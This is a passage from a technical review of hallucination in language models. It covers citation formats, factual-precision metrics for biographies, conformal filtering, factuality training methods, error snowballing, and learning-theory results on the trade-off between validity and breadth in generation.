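However, hidden errors cannot fully explain the preference. Worledge and colleagues' raters found entailed answers much more useful than quoted ones, although support was only five points lower. They had good reasons, such as getting a plain "no" or an explanation that a child could follow. Hidden errors are a more plausible explanation for the high ratings of free writing and Gemini, because the raters could not see which sentences lacked support. The study did not test this directly by showing raters those sentences and asking them to rate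 the answers again.

Rewording also makes missing support harder to notice. Of the sentences in quoted answers that lacked full support, 68% had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, 67% of such sentences had a relevant citation that supported them only in part, so a reader has to open the source to find the gap.

### Quoting where the stakes are high

Worledge and colleagues recommend choosing the form of answer to suit the question. A lawyer looking for passages in case files should get quotations, while someone planning a birthday party can have free writing. High-stakes tasks that need rewording, such as explaining a medical record to a patient, are harder. For these they suggest paraphrased or entailed answers, with experts still checking the result. A system could also mix forms, quoting the most important sentence and paraphrasing the rest.

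The case for this rests on the survey and on the separate results for each kind of answer. Worledge and colleagues did not build a system that chooses between forms, so we can't tell from their study how often one would misjudge the stakes of a question, such as one about a headache, which can be trivial or urgent. Evidence on quoting systems in general is limited, since the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) found direct quotes in only one of the task types it covers.

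Agnoli and colleagues found that 17.6% of Google's overviews for the riskiest health questions had no citations, compared with 6.4% for the least risky. Risk here means the likely harm of a poor answer. The difference was smaller among short questions.

Zhang and colleagues' search for better quotes suggests another design, in which a short, plainly worded answer has enough quoted text beside each claim to support the whole claim. Readers would get the conclusion without having to open the source. This approach worked for most claims when the sources were four well-organized guidelines. The study did not test whether clinicians would check such answers faster or catch more errors.

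## Biographies written from memory

When a model writes a biography without a source, it can usually state the person's nationality and profession safely, but each date or prize it adds increases the risk of error. In this section, a hallucination is a false statement. The automatic checks look for support in Wikipedia or web search results, so they also count true statements as hallucinations when they find no evidence for them.

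FActScore made biographies a standard test. The prompt is "Tell me a bio of" and a name, and the score is the text's precision, meaning the share of its short claims that a chosen source, usually Wikipedia, supports. Suppose a biography has $N$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, and the model could add another that has a probability $p$ of being supported. The expected precision would become $(S+p)/(N+1)$, which is an improvement only if $p$ is greater than the current precision, $S/N$. A model could therefore maximize its expected precision by writing only its safest claim. A biography that said only "Marie Curie was a scientist" would have perfect precision.

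### Giving credit for detail

Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called F1 at K, which also rewards detail. $K$ is the number of supported claims a reader would want. Precision is $P = S/N$, recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, and the score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Take two invented biographies of the same person. One makes five claims, all true, and the other makes 40, of which 28 are true.

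| Biography | Precision | F1 if K = 5 | F1 if K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 5 of 5 claims true | 100% | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Long: 28 of 40 claims true | 70% | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The short text scores higher if readers want up to seven facts, and the long one scores higher if they want eight or more. The result therefore depends on $K$, the number of facts readers are assumed to want, and there is no neutral way to choose it. VeriScore, a related tool that checks claims against web searches, sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims in the responses being compared, so a model's recall depends partly on how many supported claims the other models made.

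While a text has fewer than $K$ supported claims, the score simplifies to $2S/(N+K)$, and adding a claim raises it on average if $p$ is more than half the current F1. With $K = 30$, the long biography would gain from a claim with a 41% chance of being true. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, give a more general rule. If a true claim is worth $u_1$ and a false one costs $u_2$, a writer should include a claim when

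$$p \ge \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2}$$

At a cutoff of 0.4, a false claim lowers the score by only two thirds as much as a true one raises it. Because F1 is never above 1, the cutoff is never above 0.5 until the text has $K$ supported claims. Until then, a false claim never lowers the score by more than a true one raises it, and few people would accept that weighting in a biography of themselves.

### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

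A developer can instead fix the acceptable error rate first and then keep as much text as it allows. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) do this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, using conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds. A simple version that aims for 90% of answers to be free of false claims works like this:

1. Collect answers to 99 prompts, split them into claims, give each claim a confidence score and check which claims are true.
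2. For each answer, record the score of its most confident false claim (or zero if it has none). Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only true ones.
3. Sort the 99 recorded scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above the threshold.

A new answer also has a most confident false claim. If the new prompt is like the other 99, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case all the answer's false claims are removed. For $n$ prompts and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in place $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

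A system can make a low-scoring claim less specific instead of deleting it. For example, if "born on 3 May 1871" scores too low, "born in the 1870s" might pass, because it is true in more circumstances. This uses the vagueness described at the start of the report deliberately and with a known error rate.

The guarantee does not ensure that answers are useful, since an empty answer has no false claims. It is also an average over prompts, so a system could meet it while being right about nearly every famous person and often wrong about obscure ones. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Factuality on Demand* that filtering finished answers takes extra computation and can make them less fluent.

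Raising the confidence threshold below which claims are deleted leaves fewer claims, but a larger share of them are true. Changing the threshold only trades the number of claims against their accuracy. Improving that trade-off requires more accurate drafts or confidence scores that more reliably separate true claims from false ones.

### Training a model to obey a requested level

Gong and colleagues tried to build the filter into the model, so that a user could request 80% accuracy and get it in a single pass. They used Mistral-7B, an older open model with seven billion parameters. To make training examples, they had Mistral write a biography and GPT-4 split it into claims. They asked Mistral whether each claim was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence in the claim. They then removed claims, starting with those in which Mistral had the least confidence,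 until the share of remaining claims that Wikipedia supported reached the target. Finally, GPT-4 joined those claims into a paragraph.

They did this for 500 people at ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0. That could have produced 5,000 examples but produced only 3,698, presumably because in the other cases even Mistral's most confident claim was false. After training on these examples, the model wrote biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how many of these biographies reached each level of precision.

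| Method | Level 0.8 | Level 0.9 | Level 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

At level 0.8, the gain over prompting is about seven biographies, which could be chance. The gain at level 1.0, from none to about 43, is too large to be chance. The results also imply that a user who wants 80% accuracy would do better to request 100%, since a biography with no unsupported claims meets the 0.8 level too. The trained model's average accuracy did rise with the requested level, but not reliably enough for a user to count on getting the accuracy they requested.

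Some of the misses are unavoidable. The prompt sets a confidence level for the information the model includes, but a biography passes the test only if at least that share of its claims is right. If a biography has ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, at least eight will be true only 68% of the time, though that is still far above 18.7%.

Whether the trained model offers a better trade-off depends on how much information its biographies contain, which the paper defines inconsistently. Its introduction defines informativeness as the number of supported claims relative to length, but its measurement section defines it as the total number of claims, right or wrong. The results appear to use the total. This works reasonably well for comparing methods with equal precision, because the one with more claims also has more true ones. The introduction's definition would be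 a worse measure of how much a biography contains, since a biography cut in half can have as many supported claims per word as before.

By total count, the trained model wrote somewhat more than the prompted one at the same accuracy. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap "is not large" and that both methods filter in a similar way. Over most of the range, then, training changes the balance between accuracy and amount written but barely improves the trade-off. Only the trained model produced fully supported biographies, at its strictest setting. But Gong and colleagues report only that these biographies contained some information, so they may be very short.

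### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Reinforcement learning could improve the curve itself by changing what the model writes in the first place. Rewarding precision alone would shrink answers toward their safest claim, much as an entailment reward can shrink summaries. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds two terms to the reward. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the reward is

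$$r = \frac{S}{N} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu \times \text{relevance}$$

where a language model judges relevance, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The logarithm gives each further supported claim a smaller bonus than the last. Without the relevance term, a model could earn that bonus by filling a biography with safe facts about the person's home town.

The weight on detail, $\lambda$, sets how much risk of error the model should accept. Suppose a draft has seven true claims out of ten. With no detail term, adding another claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 70% likely to be true. The cutoff falls to about 62% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 30% with $\lambda = 1$. By setting $\lambda$, a developer therefore chooses a point on the trade-off between accuracy and detail, but only a test can show whether training also improved the trade-off itself.

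Luo and colleagues ran such a test on 183 biographies, comparing this reward with their own method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They first had a model reason and answer. VeriScore checked each sentence of the reasoning against web searches, and they labeled a sentence "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote the answer using only facts from reliable sentences, without adding anything new. They then trained the model to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer. The trained model labels its own reasoning without searching.

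Each cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

| Model | Original | Reward for precision, detail and relevance | Reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 / 61.6 | 23.1 / 56.8 | 32.3 / 53.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.7 / 65.2 | 29.7 / 65.7 | 45.6 / 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.8 / 64.4 | 36.5 / 74.2 | 48.4 / 67.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0 / 51.5 | 28.1 / 63.0 | 43.6 / 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4 / 60.7 | 44.2 / 76.0 | 52.2 / 77.0 |

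For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, both methods raised both precision and recall, a better trade-off by this measure. The Llama results are harder to interpret because these models needed extra training to reason at all, which may account for some of the added detail. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reward increased detail but lowered precision. It had little effect on Qwen3-8B and lowered both precision and recall for Qwen3-4B.

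The labels made the two smaller Qwen models more precise but less complete, so the models may only have traded completeness for precision. The results suggest that the omissions were at least selective, with mostly unsupported claims left out. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough count of claims in units of $K$, which fell from 2.1 to 1.3 for Qwen3-8B. Supported claims made up 31% of the claims in the original biographies but only about 9% of the net reduction. Luo and colleagues did not compare their method with a filter on the original answers, which might have done as well.

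Qwen3-14B's F1 on biographies rose from 43.5 to 48.1 when it was trained on the rewritten answers alone, and to 54.7 when the training also included the labels. Luo and colleagues also changed labels at random in the finished reasoning. Marking unreliable sentences as reliable made the answers longer, and the opposite change made them shorter, so the model uses its labels to decide what to include.

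The Qwen models' answers to the test prompts became 56% to 63% shorter. Recall fell by much less, so most of the lost text contained few supported claims that counted toward the score, though it may have contained explanations that some readers wanted. In a separate test on general questions, the new answers won most comparisons for fluency, coherence and accuracy. These results call for some caution because VeriScore both provided the training labels and measured the results, so a model could have learned some of its quirks.

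Even after this training, more than half the claims in Qwen3-14B's biographies lacked support. When the original model could read retrieved passages, its F1 on biographies was 87.6, compared with 54.7 for the trained model writing from memory. Adding the training to retrieval raised the score only to 89.9. For models of this size, retrieval helps far more than training them when to stop.

Refusing to answer whole questions worked poorly for biographies. An abstention method cut Qwen3-14B's recall from 64.4% to 44.7%, and even its precision fell, probably because an answer with no claims scored zero. A biography usually mixes claims the model can get right with claims it would get wrong, so a refusal loses the correct claims too.

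### Correcting people's preferences

Developers also use preference training, described earlier for summaries and translations, on chatbots. People or other models mark which answer is better, and they may choose the more confident answer over the more accurate one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was hallucinated and the other was factual, they swapped the two. They also added 2–3 errors to some correct answers to create more pairs. The training set had 45,000 pairs.

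Let $m$ be how much training has raised the log probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the other one, $y_l$, compared with the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

Training then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\beta$ and $\sigma$ have the same meaning as in the formula for training translation models. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 if the two answers have the same label. With $\lambda = 100$, a pair that differs in factuality keeps pushing the model until $m$ is very large, while other pairs work as in ordinary preference training.

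GPT-4o-mini also scored the results out of 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination. On held-out prompts, ordinary preference training made hallucination more common in five of seven models. The new method led to a lower hallucination rate than ordinary preference training in all seven, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 42.4% to 8.4%. Gemma-2-2B's rate still rose slightly, from 9.8% to 11.6%.

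Qwen3-8B improved in both factuality and helpfulness on the held-out prompts. But on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, and the share of answers that were not helpful enough rose from 4% to 6%.

These scores provide little evidence about the trade-off in this section because the researchers did not count claims. The scores also mix factuality with other things. In one published example, an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption got 1 out of 10 for factuality, partly because it promoted illegal acts, while one that declined got 9. However, the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated when labelling the training pairs, which may have discouraged the trained model from becoming more accurate by saying less. The study does support the narrower claim that preference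 training can increase hallucination and that correcting the preferences helps.

### When one false claim leads to another

Confidence-based filters work less well if a model's confidence rises after a mistake. A model that has wrongly written that someone studied in Vienna may then name an Austrian teacher, because that fits the text so far. Researchers call this snowballing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured it in open models, using Claude with web search to check the claims. In Qwen3-8B's responses that contained both true and false claims, 50% of the claims that followed a false one were false, compared with 29% of those that followed a true one.

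Claims also became less reliable as a response went on. In Qwen3-14B's biographies, the error rate rose from 15.8% at the start to about 36% at the end, as estimated by Chakrabarti's statistical model. This gives short texts an additional advantage in precision. The rise may partly reflect the usual order of a biography, which starts with basic facts and moves on to obscure ones.

The study's title refers to its finding that the error rate grows faster in larger models, but that growth is relative to a lower starting rate. Qwen3-4B's error rate rose from 66.5% to about 92%, a smaller relative increase than Qwen3-14B's but a larger one in percentage points. Qwen3-14B was much more accurate throughout, so the title does not imply that small models write more reliable biographies.

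Chakrabarti then tried to stop the snowball by running a larger model, called the oracle, alongside the one writing. For each candidate token $x$, the disagreement between them is

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the writer's probability and $p_O$ the oracle's. When the writer strongly underrated the oracle's favorite token, the program changed the writer's probabilities for two tokens, to

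$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average disagreement. The squared term makes tokens less likely the further their disagreement is from that average, and the program sets $\nu$ to keep the average the same. This was meant to remove extreme disagreements without simply substituting the oracle's answer.

This test used open-ended factual questions rather than requests for biographies. The error rates cover only the part of each response after the disagreement, while the claim counts cover the whole response.

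| Model | False or unsupported, normal | With the oracle | Claims, normal | With the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 7.9 |

The reductions range from 35% to 74%, while the number of claims changed by less than 10% and length hardly changed. This is the clearest improvement in the trade-off among these studies, because far more of the claims were true. The method needed a second, stronger model at every step. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, from samples of only 20 to 23 responses for the Qwen and OLMo models, and calls the result a ceiling rather than a usable method.

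On the Qwen and OLMo models, settings meant to increase the spread of disagreement instead of reducing it gave little or no benefit. This counts against the possibility that any disturbance would have helped because the test used responses in which something had already gone wrong. In a follow-up experiment, Chakrabarti applied the change only between two consecutive false claims and found that 21% to 60% of the second claims were no longer false. This result is less convincing, because generating the second claim again without the change would also have produced some true ones. In Qwen3-8B's mixed responses, half the claims after a false one were true without the intervention, while the intervention corrected 33% to 39%.

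The study also found a weakness in using a model's own uncertainty to find errors. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers disagree in meaning, was about 30% lower for later false claims than for the first one. Qwen3-8B made more than twice as many of these later errors as first errors. A filter based on this kind of uncertainty would be more likely to delete the first mistake and keep those that followed from it. Luo and colleagues' labels may be more reliable for these later errors because the model learned them from web checks, but nobody seems to have tested this.

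### Does less hallucination mean less creativity?

Facts are not all that people want from a model writing from memory. A scientist looking for hypotheses might prefer unusual ideas, even if some are wrong. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested whether three common remedies for hallucination make models less inventive:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and then revise.
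- DoLa subtracts the predictions of an early layer of the network from those of the final layer, to favor words that the model settles on late.
- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The models had one to 70 billion parameters. The coding test measured originality as the share of programming techniques in a solution that appeared in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. The story test measured it as the variety of word sequences. None of the remedies much changed convergent creativity, which means solving a problem within its constraints.

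Chain of Verification increased originality in most models, by up to about 12.5% on code and by 5% to 8% on stories for the two Llama models tested. DoLa usually reduced it by 1% to 3%, though the smallest Llama model's originality fell by about 8% on stories. Retrieval, tested only on code, made no consistent difference, but the retrieved tutorials often had little to do with the problems.

Banerjee and colleagues suspected that DoLa subtracts the part of the network that produces unusual ideas. They trained simple classifiers to predict originality from the activity in each layer, and classifiers using the early layers predicted it best. Amplifying the layers most associated with originality and suppressing the least associated ones increased originality in Llama and a Qwen coding model without harming convergent creativity.

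The changes are mostly small, and the measures are crude. The coding score gives credit for an unusual technique even if the program doesn't work, and a story can have varied wording but still have a stale plot. Banerjee and colleagues did not check whether the remedies reduced false statements in these tasks, so the results don't show how much originality is lost for a given gain in accuracy. They also tested none of the training methods described above, which teach a model to leave out information it is uncertain about. Those omissions could matter more to someone looking for new ideas than a small change in decoding.

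## A theorem on validity against breadth

The remedies for false claims in biographies often made a model write less. A branch of learning theory uses a simple game in place of language to examine whether some narrowing is unavoidable for any system. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from a list of candidate languages, each an infinite set of strings, such as all the sentences that a certain grammar allows. The list can be infinite but must be countable, meaning that every candidate has a numbered place on it.

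An opponent secretly picks one candidate, the target $K$, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each string appears eventually. After every example, the algorithm must output a string. It can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it gets no feedback on its own outputs. The algorithm generates in the limit if, from some point on, every output is a string of $K$ that the opponent has not yet shown.

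In this section, a string is valid if it belongs to $K$, and a hallucination is an output outside $K$. Breadth is how much of $K$ the algorithm can produce.

### Playing safe with numbers

Numbers can stand in for strings. Let $A_j$ contain the numbers from 1 to $j$ and all the powers of ten (1, 10, 100 and so on), and let $A_\infty$ contain every positive integer. Each $A_j$ lies inside $A_{j+1}$ and inside $A_\infty$. The candidates are $A_\infty, A_1, A_2, A_3$ and so on.

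| Examples so far | Candidates that fit | New numbers that all of these contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10 | $A_\infty$, $A_1$ and up | 100, 1,000, … |
| 1, 10, 3 | $A_\infty$, $A_3$ and up | 2, 100, 1,000, … |
| 1, 10, 3, 7 | $A_\infty$, $A_7$ and up | 2, 4, 5, 6, 100, 1,000, … |

The numbers in the last column are safe because they are valid whichever remaining candidate is the target. After the examples in the last row, 8 is not safe, because $A_8$ contains it and $A_7$ does not. An algorithm that chooses only safe numbers never makes a mistake in this game.

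But suppose the target is $A_\infty$ and the opponent shows 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. Once the opponent has shown every number up to 7, only powers of ten are safe, and the same is true at every later step. The algorithm will output six of the first million numbers: 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. Every output is valid, but the outputs make up a vanishing share of the target.

No algorithm can always work out which candidate is the target, a task called identification, however many examples it waits for, because any finite set of examples from $A_\infty$ also fits some $A_j$. The opponent can show powers of ten until the algorithm names $A_1$, which it must do at some point in case $A_1$ is the target. The opponent then shows 2 and waits for the algorithm to name $A_2$, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent shows every positive integer, so the target is $A_\infty$,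 yet the algorithm has named a wrong set infinitely many times. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identification from valid examples alone is impossible even for some simple families of languages. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists of candidates allow it, and few do.

### Valid output for every countable list

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, unlike identification, is possible for every countable list of candidate languages. Their algorithm can't simply output new strings shared by every candidate that fits the examples, because on some lists there are none. It also can't just try the candidates in order and drop each one when an example contradicts it. If a candidate that contains all of $K$ plus other strings comes before $K$ on the list, no example will ever contradict it, and the algorithm may produce invalid strings from it forever.

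They call a candidate critical if it fits all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also fits. At step $t$, the algorithm looks at the first $t$ candidates, takes the last critical one and outputs a new string from it. This works for three reasons:

1. Any candidate listed before $K$ that doesn't contain all of $K$ lacks some string of $K$. The opponent eventually shows that string, which eliminates the candidate. After the last such elimination, $K$ is critical and stays critical.
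2. Critical candidates are nested, with each later one inside the earlier ones.
3. Once the algorithm's search reaches $K$'s place on the list, the last critical candidate is therefore $K$ itself or a subset of it, and every string in it is valid.

The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached this point, so it keeps moving down the list to smaller sets. Early on, its outputs can be too broad and include hallucinations. Later, they may come from an increasingly narrow part of $K$, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to mode collapse, the tendency of some generative models to produce only a few kinds of output. They left open whether every successful algorithm must lose breadth in this way.

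### Full breadth would reveal the target

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showed that for most lists some loss is unavoidable, at least under a strict definition of breadth. In their main setting the examples are random draws from a distribution that gives every string of $K$ some probability. From a set $S_n$ of $n$ examples, the algorithm builds a generator $G_n$. The support of $G_n$ is the set of strings that it has any chance at all of producing. The two requirements are

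$$\text{consistency:}\quad \Pr[\text{support}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

$$\text{breadth:}\quad \Pr[\text{support}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

as $n$ grows, where $K \setminus S_n$ means the strings of $K$ that are not among the examples. A consistent generator produces nothing invalid and repeats no example. A generator with breadth can produce every valid string it has not seen. A generator with both can produce exactly the unseen part of $K$.

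The theorem covers every generator for which a program can decide whether the generator can output a given string. This includes any system that writes one token at a time, even if it calls other software between tokens. For an ordinary language model, the program multiplies the probabilities of the string's tokens and checks whether the result is above zero. If the algorithm cannot identify the target from the list, no generator in this class achieves both consistency and breadth.

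The proof turns a generator with both properties into a method of identification. Suppose that after enough examples the support, together with the examples, is exactly $K$. A program can then test any string for membership in $K$, including strings outside the examples. It compares the results with each candidate on the list in order, testing more strings over time. Every wrong candidate ahead of $K$ differs from $K$ on some string, so it eventually fails, while $K$ never does. The program would therefore settle on $K$, which contradicts the assumption that identification is impossible. To extend the argument to random examples, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a list that cannot be identified against an opponent also cannot be identified reliably from random draws, however many there are.

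Consistency alone is much easier. A generator can achieve it for every countable list, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially as examples accumulate. Relaxing the breadth requirement slightly does not help much, since even a generator allowed to miss any finite number of valid strings cannot succeed on such lists if its support eventually stops changing. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, then constructed a list for which no generator of any kind can have full breadth, so the impossibility does not depend on restricting the class of generators.

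### Negative examples remove the conflict

The result changes if the algorithm also receives labeled examples of invalid strings. In the number game, the opponent would label every positive integer valid or invalid. If the target is $A_7$, the label "invalid" on 8 rules out $A_8$ and every larger set, including $A_\infty$, and the label "valid" on 7 rules out $A_1$ to $A_6$.

Gold's method for the general case chooses the first candidate on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong candidate before $K$ either lacks a valid string or contains an invalid one, and that string will eventually appear with its label. The method therefore identifies $K$ for any countable list, and an algorithm that has identified $K$ can generate all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that, with random labeled examples, the chance of failure again falls exponentially.

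Negative examples help because they rule out candidates that are too large. Valid examples can never do this, since a candidate that contains all of $K$ is consistent with every valid example.

### Half of the target without negative examples

Kalavasis and colleagues' definition treats breadth as all or nothing, so missing one string in a billion counts the same as missing nearly all of them. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured it by degrees. They fix an order for the strings of $K$ and count how many of the first $n$ the algorithm ever outputs during the endless game:

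$$\text{lower density} = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{strings among the first } n \text{ that the algorithm outputs}}{n}$$

The limit inferior is the lowest level that this share keeps returning to as $n$ grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have a density of zero. Kleinberg and Wei found another algorithm that generates in the limit and always has a lower density of at least 1/8. Later that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised the guarantee to 1/2, the highest possible. If the opponent shows only part of the target, with lower density $\alpha$, the algorithm still reaches $\alpha/2$.

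The limit of 1/2 applies even to an algorithm that knows $K$, because the opponent can always show the first string of $K$ that neither side has produced and so take half of the strings. By this measure, an algorithm that has to discover what is valid can guarantee as much breadth as one that knows $K$ from the start.

The number game shows how this is possible. Suppose the algorithm makes the smallest safe choice unless the opponent has just shown a new number that isn't a power of ten. In that case it gambles by outputting the smallest number that neither side has produced. If the target is $A_7$, only the numbers 2 to 7 can trigger a gamble, so the algorithm makes at most six mistakes. If the target is $A_\infty$, the algorithm gambles infinitely often, and every gamble is valid. It answers nearly every number the opponent takes with the smallest one left, so it gets about half the target.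 The general algorithm is far more complicated because it has to keep returning to larger candidates while choosing ones that are too large only finitely many times.

This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because density counts everything the algorithm outputs over unlimited time, while Kalavasis and colleagues' breadth concerns what a generator could produce at a single moment. Kleinberg and Wei also studied algorithms that choose a candidate at each step and must eventually choose only subsets of $K$. Such an algorithm can choose exactly $K$ infinitely often, but on some lists it must also keep returning to subsets with density arbitrarily close to zero. At those moments the generator would offer little variety, even though its total output over time is broad.

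### Allowing errors at a limited rate

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) drops the generous assumption of unlimited time. It ranks the strings by preference and counts a string only if the algorithm outputs it before a deadline that depends on the string's rank. On some lists, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors has a lower density of zero under this rule, however late the deadlines are.

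The sets $A_1, A_2, \dots, A_\infty$ have the structure that makes this result hold. When the target is $A_\infty$, the opponent can show only powers of ten until the deadlines for a great many other numbers have passed. The gambling algorithm would play safe all that time and miss those deadlines. To meet them, it would have to gamble without new evidence, but then it would keep making errors forever if the target were $A_7$.

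Ganju and colleagues show that an algorithm can reach the full density of 1/2 even as its error rate shrinks to zero, provided the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank. For example, suppose the string with rank $r$ is due by step $r^2$. An error rate that shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is one in a thousand after a million steps, is enough to reach that density, while one that shrinks faster leaves a density of zero on some lists. If the deadlines are only proportional to rank, no vanishing error rate is enough. In this version of the game, allowing hallucination does increase breadth, and the error rate required can be calculated.

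In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) remove the deadlines and ask what an algorithm can do if it may keep making errors forever, in up to a fraction $\beta$ of its steps. Allowing errors does not expand what an algorithm can generate on countable lists, so they study uncountable collections, which are too large to put in a numbered list.

One of their collections uses a tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth $d$ holds $d$ strings. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. Once the opponent shows a string from a node, the node's other strings must also be valid, so the algorithm can output one of them. It risks an error only when the opponent has just shown all of a node's strings. Showing all the strings in the first $m$ nodes on a path takes $m(m+1)/2$ examples, so there can be at most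 99 errors in the first 5,000 steps and 999 in the first 500,000. The error rate tends to zero, but no algorithm can generate from this collection with only finitely many errors, because each time the opponent finishes a node it can choose a branch that makes the algorithm's latest guess wrong.

Other collections form a strict hierarchy. For every rate $\beta$ above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection that an algorithm can generate with error rate $\beta$ but no lower. If the collection contains every infinite set of numbers, the opponent can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a valid output.

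The hierarchy also includes breadth. For any $\beta$ above zero and any density $\alpha$ up to 1/2, some collection allows exactly that combination. On such a collection, accepting less breadth does not make a lower error rate possible, and accepting more errors does not make more breadth possible. The paper leaves open whether accepting more errors can increase density on other collections, without deadlines.

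An algorithm can have a low error rate per step even when a large share of the distinct strings it generates are wrong, because it may repeat a few correct ones. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore proved the hierarchy again for algorithms that never repeat a string.

These results are far removed from practical use. The languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable list, so an uncountable collection must include languages that no program can recognize. The deadline result is more relevant because it holds for countable lists and users can't wait forever.

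### What carries over to real models

The impossibility theorem formally covers today's language models, but its definition of consistency has no degrees. A model that samples without excluding improbable tokens gives every possible string some probability. It therefore has full breadth and is inconsistent, whether it is wrong in half its answers or one in a billion. Excluding improbable tokens could make a model consistent, and the theorem then implies that the model would lose some valid strings. The theorem does not specify how many, how often a user would have wanted them, or how frequent errors must be. The statistical bound for calibrated models, covered in the next section, does give an error rate.

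The game also has no source text. An output is valid if it belongs to one fixed set, so the task is closer to writing from memory than to summarizing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their positive result to prompts, where the output must continue a given opening, and Kalavasis and colleagues report that most of their own results extend this way too. The main version of the extension requires every prompt to have arbitrarily long valid continuations under every candidate. It therefore does not cover a request for a one-sentence summary, even if the article is treated as the prompt and a faithful summary as a valid continuation.

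A bigger difference is that breadth means the variety of possible outputs, while a reader usually wants one informative answer. For the invented article about the toy museum in Oslo, a system that could write only "Water damage will shut an Oslo museum for nine months" would lack breadth, although that summary serves most readers well. A system that wrote "A museum will close" 99.9% of the time could still have full breadth, as long as every other faithful summary remained possible. The theorem therefore does not show that a faithful summary must be short, vague or copied, or that a truthful biography must leave out dates. It applies more directly where people want variety, as in fiction or a search for new hypotheses.

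Kalavasis and colleagues see their theorem as an argument for post-training, in which developers train a model further on human feedback. Feedback can identify a model's invalid outputs, which examples of good text cannot do, and in the theory this information makes both consistency and breadth possible. They describe this as further theoretical evidence that human feedback can reduce hallucination while limiting mode collapse.

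The general point is sound, but actual feedback is much weaker than the proof requires. In the proof, every string eventually receives a correct label. Developers can label only a tiny sample of a model's possible outputs, and labelers make mistakes. Much feedback is also just a preference between two answers, and the preferred answer may be false.

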